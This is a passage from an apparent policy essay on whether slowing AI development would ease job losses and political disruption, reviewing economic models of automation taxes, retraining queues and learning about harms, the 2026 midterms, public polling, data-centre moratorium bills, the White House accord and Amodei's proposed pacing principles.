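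Their fuller study, *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), covers elections from 2000 to 2016. In presidential elections, counties with more exposure to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans. In congressional elections, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Both shifts came at the expense of moderate Democrats.

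European evidence is similar. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports raised the radical right's share of the vote by about 1.7 percentage points, when those parties averaged around 5%. With Massimo Anelli, they later studied robots in 13 countries in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). Looking at people's current jobs would have missed the worst affected, such as a welder who now drives a taxi. They therefore estimated the jobs each person would probably have held before robots arrived:

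exposure = chance of holding each job × how easily a robot could do it, summed over all jobs × national pace of robot adoption

People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and globalisation.

This method would work well for studying AI, because it could count a graduate who never got the office job she would have had ten years ago. The results are harder to apply to AI. Robots and imports hit factory towns, where lost wages also closed shops and lowered house prices. Office jobs are concentrated in large cities, which in the United States already tend to vote heavily for one party. The clearest change in jobs so far affects people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people.

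Technology also makes some voters more supportive of the political status quo. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 as their industries adopted computers. Workers with moderate or high education gained economically and became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. If AI displaces people like them, it might turn them against the status quo. Peter Turchin, who studies long-run political instability, argues that it often follows when a society has more ambitious, educated people than good positions for them. His theory is controversial, but it suggests that disappointed graduates could be disruptive out of proportion to their numbers.

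In Europe, parties that gained votes from automation mostly campaigned against immigration, not against robots. With AI, voters may also blame the companies and their owners, because they are well known. Anger about lost jobs could then lead to laws on AI instead of hostility toward a group that didn't cause the losses.

### Institutions with too much to read

AI makes it easy to write an application, an objection or a lawsuit, but someone still has to read it. One small, measured case is STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which received about 800 submissions at its previous editions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. According to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions,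 made submissions public under the authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. It also allowed reviewers to use AI.

STOC changed its rules within a single cycle, but submissions still doubled. Some of the extra papers may be good, since AI can now prove important results, but good papers also take time to review.

Public bodies can also fall far behind when AI increases demand, even if they work as well as before. Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 950. If AI helps 20% more people to apply, it receives 1,140, and the queue grows by 140 a month. After a year, a new applicant waits about seven weeks. If claims double instead, the wait after a year is nearly eleven months. If AI also helped officials decide claims 20% faster, the office could handle the 20% increase without a queue.

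Some agencies have already had to limit how many applications they accept. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that some scientists had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, and suspected that AI had written some of them. From September 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments even before language models. When the Federal Communications Commission asked in 2017 whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Language models would make fake comments harder to filter, because each could be worded differently.

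The best-known figure on AI in the courts comes from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 500 cases in which a court had dealt with material that AI had invented, typically citations of judgments that don't exist. Each case takes up some of a judge's or opposing lawyer's time, but the total is weak evidence of how many more claims courts receive. Good figures are also lacking on how much AI adds to benefit claims.

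Conferences and funding agencies can limit how much each person submits, but courts can't easily limit how many lawsuits a tenant files in a year, and a benefits office has to consider everyone who is entitled to apply. These institutions need more staff, better tools or a change in the law, all of which take longer than changing a conference's rules. Using AI also takes preparation. Bode and Groome report that American election officials often lack access to useful AI tools, and that those with access may lack the skills or time to use them.

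### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Two of these are forms of social disruption that people believed they had already seen.

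Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Politicians can still act on an issue that few voters put first, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well. In such a one-sided election, however, many candidates would have won or lost whatever their views on AI. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

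The result is also weak evidence that AI is already creating economic grievances. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and high interest rates and inflation could also have angered voters. A better test would compare how votes changed in places with similar incomes and politics but different exposure to AI, as the studies of robots did.

### What the public fears, and whether it wants AI to slow down

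Americans worry about AI's effect on politics at least as much as its effect on jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 77% were concerned that people could use AI to cause political chaos, 71% were concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and about 61% were concerned about how much electricity it uses. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the median share who were more concerned than excited was lower, at 34%.

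Most Americans also favour caution over speed. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9% wanted it to put speed first. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up.

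These polls predate most of this year's progress and incidents, and none shows that people want AI slowed because of jobs or elections. Gallup's respondents accepted a slower pace in exchange for safety rules, which is different from wanting it for its own sake. YouGov didn't mention the possible downsides of a delay in its question. Someone who favours slowing down in general might answer differently if told that it could delay a cancer treatment, or that their electricity bill could rise if AI development continues at its present speed.

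## Whether a slower pace would reduce the harm

Several economists have calculated how fast an economy should adopt a technology that displaces workers. Most of them conclude that firms adopt it too quickly and that a temporary tax on its use would help. They give much less support to slowing the invention of better technology, which is what pacing would do. Their best-known models describe robots, office software and Chinese imports, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

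### Workers who can't borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two problems that displaced workers face. Moving to a new occupation takes time, and banks rarely lend against wages that workers hope to earn later. When a machine takes over a worker's occupation, her income drops, then partly recovers once she has moved. She would like to borrow to get through the low-income years but can't.

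Suppose automating an office sooner costs a filing clerk $1,000 this year but gains her $1,200 in five years, because automation will have raised pay in her next occupation. If she could borrow the $1,000 at 2% interest, she would repay about $1,100 and be about $100 better off. Without a loan, she loses the money when she needs it most. The firm's owners discount later gains at the market interest rate, so they automate sooner than they would if they preferred money now to money later as strongly as the clerk does.

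Beraja and Zorzi conclude that even a government with no wish to redistribute income should slow automation. Falk and Tsoukalas base the automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* on lost sales, but Beraja and Zorzi's argument would hold even if total spending never fell.

The two economists fitted their model to routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, which made up 56% of employment in 1980. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy taxes firms' investment in automation and lengthens this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, peaks near 7% after a decade and disappears by about year 25.

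| Group | Effect of the tax on welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

These percentages are equivalent to permanent changes in consumption, so the overall gain is worth $20 for every $10,000 a household spends. Workers in other occupations lose because automation would have raised their pay sooner. Later generations lose because the tax reduces company dividends. The tax closes more than half the welfare gap between the two groups of existing workers.

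A gain of 0.20% is small, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that to achieve the same result with cash, the government would have to give each affected worker about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

The case for slowing automation disappears if the government can solve the borrowing problem another way, such as by lending to displaced workers and collecting repayments from their later earnings. Slowing automation also does not always require a new tax. Many governments subsidise investment in machinery and could temporarily cut those subsidies, as South Korea did when it reduced its tax credits for automation.

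### How slowly people leave a shrinking occupation

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a similar tax for a different reason. They treat displacement as bad luck that strikes some of a group of otherwise similar people, and they ask how a government could cushion it. In their model, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job:

wage in the disrupted job = cost of the machine × (1 + tax)

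If a machine does a clerk's daily work for $80, clerks' pay falls to $80 a day. A 10% tax on the machine raises their pay to $88. This tax helps only people still in the disrupted job. Income support is less precisely targeted, because officials can't easily tell whose pay fell because of a machine. As people leave the job, the tax helps fewer people, so the government should phase it out.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best tax on automating routine jobs in the United States was 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995. It then falls, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. Without a tax, automation left the disrupted workers 1–3% worse off and other workers about 8% better off. The tax would have turned the disrupted workers' loss into a gain of up to 1% and reduced the other workers' gain by one or two percentage points. When people in the model can save, the best policy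 blocks automation completely for about five years. This works like announcing a technology in advance, which gives workers time to save or move before it arrives.

The tax lasts so long because people leave disrupted jobs slowly. Americans who had routine jobs in 1985 went on to suffer about 70% of the fall in those jobs' relative wages, which suggests that few of them escaped to something better. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% moved each year. The share still in the disrupted job after t years is then

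share remaining = e^(−0.027 × t)

After 5 years, 87% of the workers remain, and after 10 years, 76% do. It takes about 26 years for half to leave. The model also includes a 2% yearly turnover between generations, as young people start their careers in other occupations. With both effects included, the disrupted workforce halves in about 15 years.

The table uses a simple example to show how much a slower change would help at this rate. Pay in a disrupted job falls steadily to 30% below pay elsewhere, over either 5 or 25 years, and anyone who leaves earns the normal wage again immediately. The example ignores retirement.

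| | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original workers still in the job when the fall is complete | 87% | 51% |
| Average loss in the first 25 years, in years of normal pay | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| The same loss if nobody could change jobs | 6.8 | 3.8 |

Spreading the change over 25 years reduces the average loss by about 49%. But it would reduce the loss by 44% even if nobody could change jobs, because the pay cut would arrive later. Most of the benefit therefore comes from delaying the harm rather than from giving people time to change jobs. The delay still helps a 50-year-old clerk who can retire before the worst of it, but it also means that everyone who would have gained from cheaper services has to wait.

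The 2.7% rate may not apply to AI. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, 10% of workers change occupation each year before automation starts, counting moves in both directions. Higher rates weaken the case for gradual change. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which removed most of its trade protection within two years of 1990. They concluded that such a fast reform would have been best only if about 20% of affected workers could move each year, but the actual rate was around 3%.

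A tax that supports wages in a disrupted job also gives people less reason to leave it. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, they recommend ending the tax sooner, and in some cases following it with a subsidy for automation.

### Taxing AI's use and slowing its invention

Lehr and Restrepo also found that halving the rate of progress of the technology itself would have reduced Americans' welfare by 0.42%, even with no automation tax in place. They used a utilitarian measure of welfare, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and counts an extra dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Even by this measure, the displaced workers' gains were smaller than everyone else's losses.

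The example of the clerks shows why this result differs from the one for the tax. With the tax, a day of machine work costs $80 to produce, clerks earn $88 a day, and the government collects an $8 tax that it can return to households. If slower research leaves a day of machine work costing $88 to produce, clerks still earn $88, but the extra $8 is used up in production and nobody receives it. Over a million days of machine work, the tax moves $8 million from one group to another, while under slower research the same work uses up $8 million more in resources.

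The tax is also wasteful, because people end up doing some work that a machine could do for less. But a small tax affects only a little work and wastes at most a few dollars per day of that work. A government with the best tax in place should therefore always welcome faster progress, because it could raise the tax to get the same effect on wages as slower progress, and keep the revenue.

The strongest economic objection to slowing AI development as a remedy for job losses is that an agreement among AI laboratories to delay their next models would give displaced workers more time but raise no money for governments to help them. A tax on AI that replaces workers would raise that money and let research continue, including research that leads to new medicines.

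The objection assumes that the government can identify which uses of AI replace workers and adjust the tax as those workers move to other jobs. If it can't, the choice is between slower progress and no intervention, and Lehr and Restrepo say that either could be better. Slower progress is more likely to help if displaced workers suffer large losses and take a long time to change jobs, and if the technology improves suddenly at first. Routine automation after 1985 didn't meet these conditions strongly enough, but AI would under some forecasts. Lehr and Restrepo didn't repeat the calculation for AI, so the loss of 0.42% doesn't show whether slowing AI would help.

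Developers could also charge more, which would slow adoption without slowing research. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, conclude that an AI company concerned about labour-market stability should at first charge more than the price that maximises profit, especially if its AI may displace people on low incomes. But the higher price would keep AI from some people who would benefit from it, and few investors would welcome the lower profit.

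*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing the profits a dominant AI company earns from high prices wouldn't raise enough to compensate displaced workers early in the transition, because those profits would grow more slowly than the cost of compensation. The government would also have to tax workers whose pay AI raises. Later on, the profits would be sufficient. Compensation is therefore hardest to finance in the first years, when the displaced workers Beraja and Zorzi describe most need to borrow.

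Economists also disagree about when a tax should start. Beraja and Zorzi's tax starts as soon as automation does. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), companies' growing use of AI does not justify a tax until cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which the paper says could happen soon.

### When retraining has a queue

Retraining many people at once may be harder than retraining the same number over a longer period, because instructors and course places are limited. Lehr and Restrepo mention this important reason for gradual change but leave it out of their calculations. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a model of AI adoption around this limit on retraining.

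He assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of the work people do, whatever the pace, and that a tenth of this has already happened. Displaced workers join a queue to retrain and find new work. The number who succeed each year depends on the length of the queue and on capacity, the most people the system can handle in a year:

successes per year = capacity × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue ÷ capacity))

The 1.26 comes from American training records and means that a typical worker would need about nine and a half months without congestion. Suppose capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year. If 2% of the workforce is in the queue, about 1.6% of the workforce succeeds each year, and the average wait is a little over a year. If the queue grows to 10%, only about 2.6% succeeds, and the average wait is nearly four years. Some people give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming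 disability benefits.

Levy Yeyati compares AI adoption that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level with adoption that takes 4.4 years. At the faster pace, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% to 26%. Almost a third of the workforce is eventually displaced in both cases, so the faster pace causes an extra 5.7% of all workers to leave permanently.

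The queue also creates an externality. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the other people in the queue 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years, partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. A firm that postponed a layoff until the queue was shorter would help other firms' former employees, but it would have no financial reason to wait.

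Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates the total increase in labour productivity that AI would have to produce for the faster pace to be worthwhile. He values the time of people who stop working at 58% of their pay when measuring welfare and at zero when measuring output.

| Capacity, as a share of the workforce per year | Productivity gain needed (welfare) | Productivity gain needed (output) |
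|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

For comparison, he uses OECD estimates that imply AI could raise productivity by about 4% or 9% over ten years. At the middle capacity of 2.63%, the slower pace is better under the lower estimate. Under the higher estimate, the faster pace gives higher welfare but not higher output.

This partly answers the objection to pacing. In Levy Yeyati's model, slower adoption delays the whole productivity gain and raises no revenue, so it is more like slower invention than a tax. It can still be the better choice because it prevents a queue that Lehr and Restrepo's model doesn't include.

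The required gain is lower again at the smallest capacity, because many people give up even when change is slow, so slowing down prevents fewer people from giving up. A slower pace is therefore most useful in a country with a retraining system that works but could be overwhelmed. Where there is hardly any retraining system, building one matters more than slowing down. In an earlier version, *Too Fast to Adjust* (February 2026), Levy Yeyati concluded that better retraining makes a faster pace desirable, and that the best speed is always slower than the one the market produces. The newer version compares particular speeds and doesn't claim to identify the best one.

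The largest gap in the model is that nobody has measured how many people can move into new work each year. The middle figure implies roughly 4.5 million in an American workforce of about 170 million. The main federal training programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, though most people who change occupation do so without it. The share of work that AI will automate is also an assumption. A productivity gain of 3.8% would justify the faster pace if AI eventually automated 25% of work, but the gain would have to be 9.9% if it automated 45%.

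The OECD estimates also date from 2024, before AI agents improved so quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by about a third by 2030. Some of that extra output comes from added investment, which Levy Yeyati would subtract, but the rest would probably still be large enough to justify the faster pace by his measures. Those measures, however, give equal weight to a dollar lost by a displaced worker and a dollar gained by a shareholder, so the most disruptive scenario would count as a success even though its gains go to owners of capital and to workers whom AI didn't displace.

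*How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want*, a commentary from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, takes a similar view of the benefits. It argues that productivity growth of even 5% or 6% a year would clearly be worth the disruption, "given our system's ability to absorb and address" it, which is the same ability Levy Yeyati had to assume.

The economists Chequer, Herkenhoff and their colleagues are more optimistic about retraining. In *Labor, Despite AI*, they estimated a model in which AI improves dramatically over the next 20 years, the cost of adopting it falls by 90%, and the amount of work exposed to it grows ninefold. Unemployment in the model still stays below 6.5% in the long run, because workers retrain and remain useful both in production and as a source of data for AI. A 0.7% tax on profits and data sales would pay for an insurance fund for displaced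 workers.

These results may conflict with Levy Yeyati's less than they seem to. Twenty years is longer than even his slower transition, so a retraining system would have more time to retrain workers. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, who account for most of the lasting harm in his model.

### Waiting to find out what goes wrong

A slower pace might also help people discover a technology's dangers before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to be seriously harmful. The harm could be mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy, or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If the harm appears, some industries will be unable to stop using the technology. Schools, in their example, might not be able to remove chatbots even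 after learning that pupils do worse with them.

An industry should start using the technology when

extra output now > yearly chance that the harm appears × chance of being unable to stop × loss from being stuck with it

Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so more industries can safely adopt the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using it can't switch back to the old technology. The chance that it is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, adoption should take about 40 years.

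If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth favors slower adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them, while an irreversible mistake could spoil them all.

The second reason depends on some extreme assumptions. The model discounts the future by 4% a year, and permanent growth of 3.8% almost cancels the discount, which makes the distant future overwhelmingly important. The method stops working if permanent growth reaches 4%. A ten-year burst of much faster growth, like the one some economists imagine for AI, would be a different problem. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the reasoning and are not a schedule a government could adopt.

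In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving while industries wait to use it, so the model supports slower adoption more directly than slower invention. The economists recommend taxing the technology's use in the industries where it could do the most social harm, or temporarily keeping it out of them. A bank might have to wait, while a furniture designer could start at once. Without such rules, a company will consider only the harm to itself. They point out that a social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

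The argument for waiting depends on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover it as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He instead assumes learning by doing, in which people discover harm by using AI and are more likely to notice it when more people use it.

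Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm worth 3 in each. The expected harm per period is 1.05, slightly more than the benefit, so a government that could learn nothing more should reject it. But suppose that using AI everywhere for one period would reveal whether it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table gives the expected result over both periods combined.

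| Use of AI in the first period | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere | +0.54 | −0.10 |
| In 46% of cases | Less than +0.54 | +0.09 |

If people can stop using AI, the government should try it everywhere, accepting a small expected loss, and abandon it if it proves harmful. If they can't stop, full adoption is too dangerous, but a large trial is still better than waiting. A government that initially expected AI to be beneficial should also be more cautious when adoption is irreversible.

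Learning about AI's harms takes both laboratory tests and real use. A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice before anyone relies on it, but it cannot show whether companies will stop hiring junior accountants or pupils will lose interest in writing. Gans notes that such effects depend on the responses of many people over a long period. A government that kept AI out of offices would therefore learn little about how it displaces workers.

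But people also learn slowly from using AI. After three and a half years of chatbots, economists still couldn't say how much of the fall in hiring of young people was due to AI. Some of the harm is also hard to undo, because a graduate who spends those years outside her profession doesn't get them back when the evidence becomes clear. Displacement therefore fits the last column of the table better than the middle one. That favours adopting AI in stages, with some regions or public agencies going first so that researchers can compare them with the rest.

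Gans suggests preparing for harm as well as looking for it, for example through better social security or tools against misinformation. If a government has prepared well, a harm does less damage, so the government has less need to delay AI, or to rush it into use to find out what will go wrong.

### If AI is faster and broader than earlier automation

Beraja and Zorzi studied routine jobs that declined over decades. They report that slowing automation produces larger gains when wages in the affected occupations fall behind more quickly than they did in the historical data. They don't say how much larger, but the finding suggests that the 0.20% gain understates the benefit of slowing fast-moving AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts more disruption if AI agents learn to work independently within a few years.

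However, a short delay would do little to help people move to other jobs. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 2.7% a year, stretching a five-year change to seven years would reduce the share of workers still in the disrupted job from 87% to 83%. Most proposals for pacing involve delays of this length. A much longer delay would help more, but it would also postpone AI's benefits. Two extra years would be more useful to a retraining system that was about to run out of places, or to a legislature that had already drafted a law.

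AI may also displace different people than factory automation did. Experienced office workers usually have more savings than factory workers, so they have less need to borrow while they look for a new job. But the workers most affected so far are in their early twenties, with few savings and often student debt. Beraja and Zorzi's argument fits them well, although many of them are looking for a first job rather than replacing one they lost.

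The breadth of automation is a more serious difficulty than its speed. In both models of routine automation, displaced workers eventually reach occupations where pay is rising, and the tax falls to zero as they do. Economists have little evidence on how easily people would move to other occupations if AI affected most kinds of office work at once. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, lets users assume either that workers move freely to tasks AI can't do or that they never move.

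If AI eventually does nearly everything more cheaply than people, Beraja and Zorzi's clerk has no higher income to borrow against, and Levy Yeyati's queue leads to no job. A slower pace would then only postpone the loss. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), researchers had workers judge AI's performance on thousands of realistic tasks and found rapid improvement across many kinds of work at once. They thought in April that governments still had time to build institutions that could respond. AI research has sped up since then, so governments may have less time than the researchers believed.

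## What could be slowed, and whether rivals would comply

Governments could limit how developers build new models, how soon they release them, or how customers use them. Limits on building new models would do little about job losses that existing ones could cause, and limits on use would still let developers race to build more. A country can tax automation without other countries' cooperation, but if it slows only its own developers, a foreign rival may take the lead.

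### Which harms each measure would reach

| Measure | What it slows | When it would affect jobs and politics | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Frontier development | Mostly after several years | More efficient training |
| Limit on automated AI research | Recursive self-improvement | If progress would otherwise have sped up | Secret use inside a laboratory |
| Delayed release | Adoption of the newest models | Within months | Switching to a rival's model |
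| Data-centre moratorium | Development and adoption | After a year or more | Building abroad |
| Automation tax | Replacement of workers | Soon, but only for jobs | Moving the work abroad |
| Sector rules on use | Adoption in one field | Soon, in that field | Unofficial use by staff |

A cap on training usually limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train one model. California's 2025 disclosure law uses the same measure and covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at California's level would not have stopped those models.

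Automated AI research could be limited by a waiting period or a cap on research computing. Under a waiting period, a company could not use a new model to help build its successor for weeks or months. Under a cap, it could use the model immediately but would have less computing power for experiments. Lifland (2026) supports both in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project. Either would protect office workers mainly from later, steeper job losses.

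Delaying a release keeps the newest model out of offices, but the developer can still use it for research. When the developer does release a model, customers may get two or three improvements at once, which would make the change more abrupt.

Automation taxes and sector rules suit job displacement better than a slowdown does, and the economic models support taxing adoption over slowing progress. If insurers had to let every customer speak to a person, some call-centre jobs would survive whatever AI model the insurers used. But a tax on replacing workers would do nothing about fake accounts posing as citizens on social media, which would need a separate rule, such as requiring platforms to check that accounts belong to people.

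### The data-centre moratorium bills

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, is probably the clearest attempt so far to turn the argument from disruption into law. The bill would pause new data centres until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also gave the political aim of slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal law for AI surveillance by the government, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

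Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in June. It would ban building or expanding data centres until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety impacts, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counted nine Democratic co-sponsors. PBS thought in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but nine co-sponsors is a small share of the party, and President Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI.

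A moratorium on new data centres would slow both frontier development and adoption, because companies use the same centres to train models and to answer customers' requests. The slowdown would be gradual because existing centres would keep running. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient each year, the same computers could do three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. The most certain effect would be on local electricity and water use, which many opponents of data centres care about most.

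The bill is meant to allow for Congress's slowness, but its ban also lasts until Congress agrees on a comprehensive law. If that takes six years, the ban lasts six years. Legislators who want AI stopped for good would have a reason to block that law.

### Whether unused capability makes a slowdown pointless

Critics object that slowing frontier development would do little to limit disruption to jobs or politics for years. Businesses have barely begun to use the AI they already have. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for about 4% of a working week. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Even if all frontier development stopped tomorrow, firms could spend years automating work with existing models, and campaigns could keep using today's persuasive chatbots.

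The reply is that it would still limit the eventual shock. Suppose AI could do 20% of office work today but actually does 2%, and each year firms close 15% of the gap between the two:

use next year = use this year + 15% × (what AI can do − use this year)

At full speed, better models add 10 percentage points a year to what AI can do. The table compares full speed with half speed, a one-year pause followed by full speed, and a permanent halt.

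| Frontier development | AI's share of office work after 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years | Points added in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8.5% | 18.7% | 46.6% | 7.7 |
| Half speed | 7.7% | 14.7% | 30.8% | 4.3 |
| One-year pause | 7.0% | 14.9% | 39.8% | 7.1 |
| Permanent halt | 7.0% | 10.6% | 15.1% | 0.9 |

The objection is right about the first two years, when even a permanent halt makes a difference of only 1.5 points. By the eighth year, developing AI at half speed makes its share of office work a third smaller than it would otherwise be. It also nearly halves the amount of work that shifts from people to AI that year, which matters more for a retraining system. A one-year pause barely reduces this yearly shift.

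These figures are only illustrative, and the 15% is the least certain. Slowing frontier development would help sooner if better models are also easier to adopt, and later if firms take much longer to reorganise. Either way, limits on development come too late for this year's graduates, who would have to be helped through taxes, sector rules or direct aid.

### The White House accord and Amodei's five principles

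On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Under the accord, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it, companies that build frontier models should monitor them during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

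The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Its four layers do not limit the speed of AI development. They deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so a company could comply fully while its customers replaced any number of workers.

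Amodei went further in November with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them, and they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
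3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Models that reach certain levels of capability can't go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

None of the five is about employment or elections. A secure, well-behaved model that could replace a million clerks would pass under the fifth. The second might apply more broadly, because Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A regulator could try to count mass unemployment as such a risk, though a court might disagree.

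The fourth principle would probably help office workers most. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the waits add up. Each model starts helping with research later, which delays its successor. Lifland calls the estimates highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even a five-month delay would give few displaced workers time to change occupation.

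### What one company's delay achieves

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

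In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Engineers who spend December finding better training methods can start the January run with a better plan than they would have had in November.

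The small figure therefore shows how little a company achieves by delaying one stage of its work, and is weaker evidence about restraint in general. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping this wait in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of white-collar work by about four. Parekh reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Reassigning senior researchers may slow its progress more than postponing the training run does.

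Rivals limit what any of these steps can do. Other things being equal,

delay to the frontier = the leader's own delay or its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter

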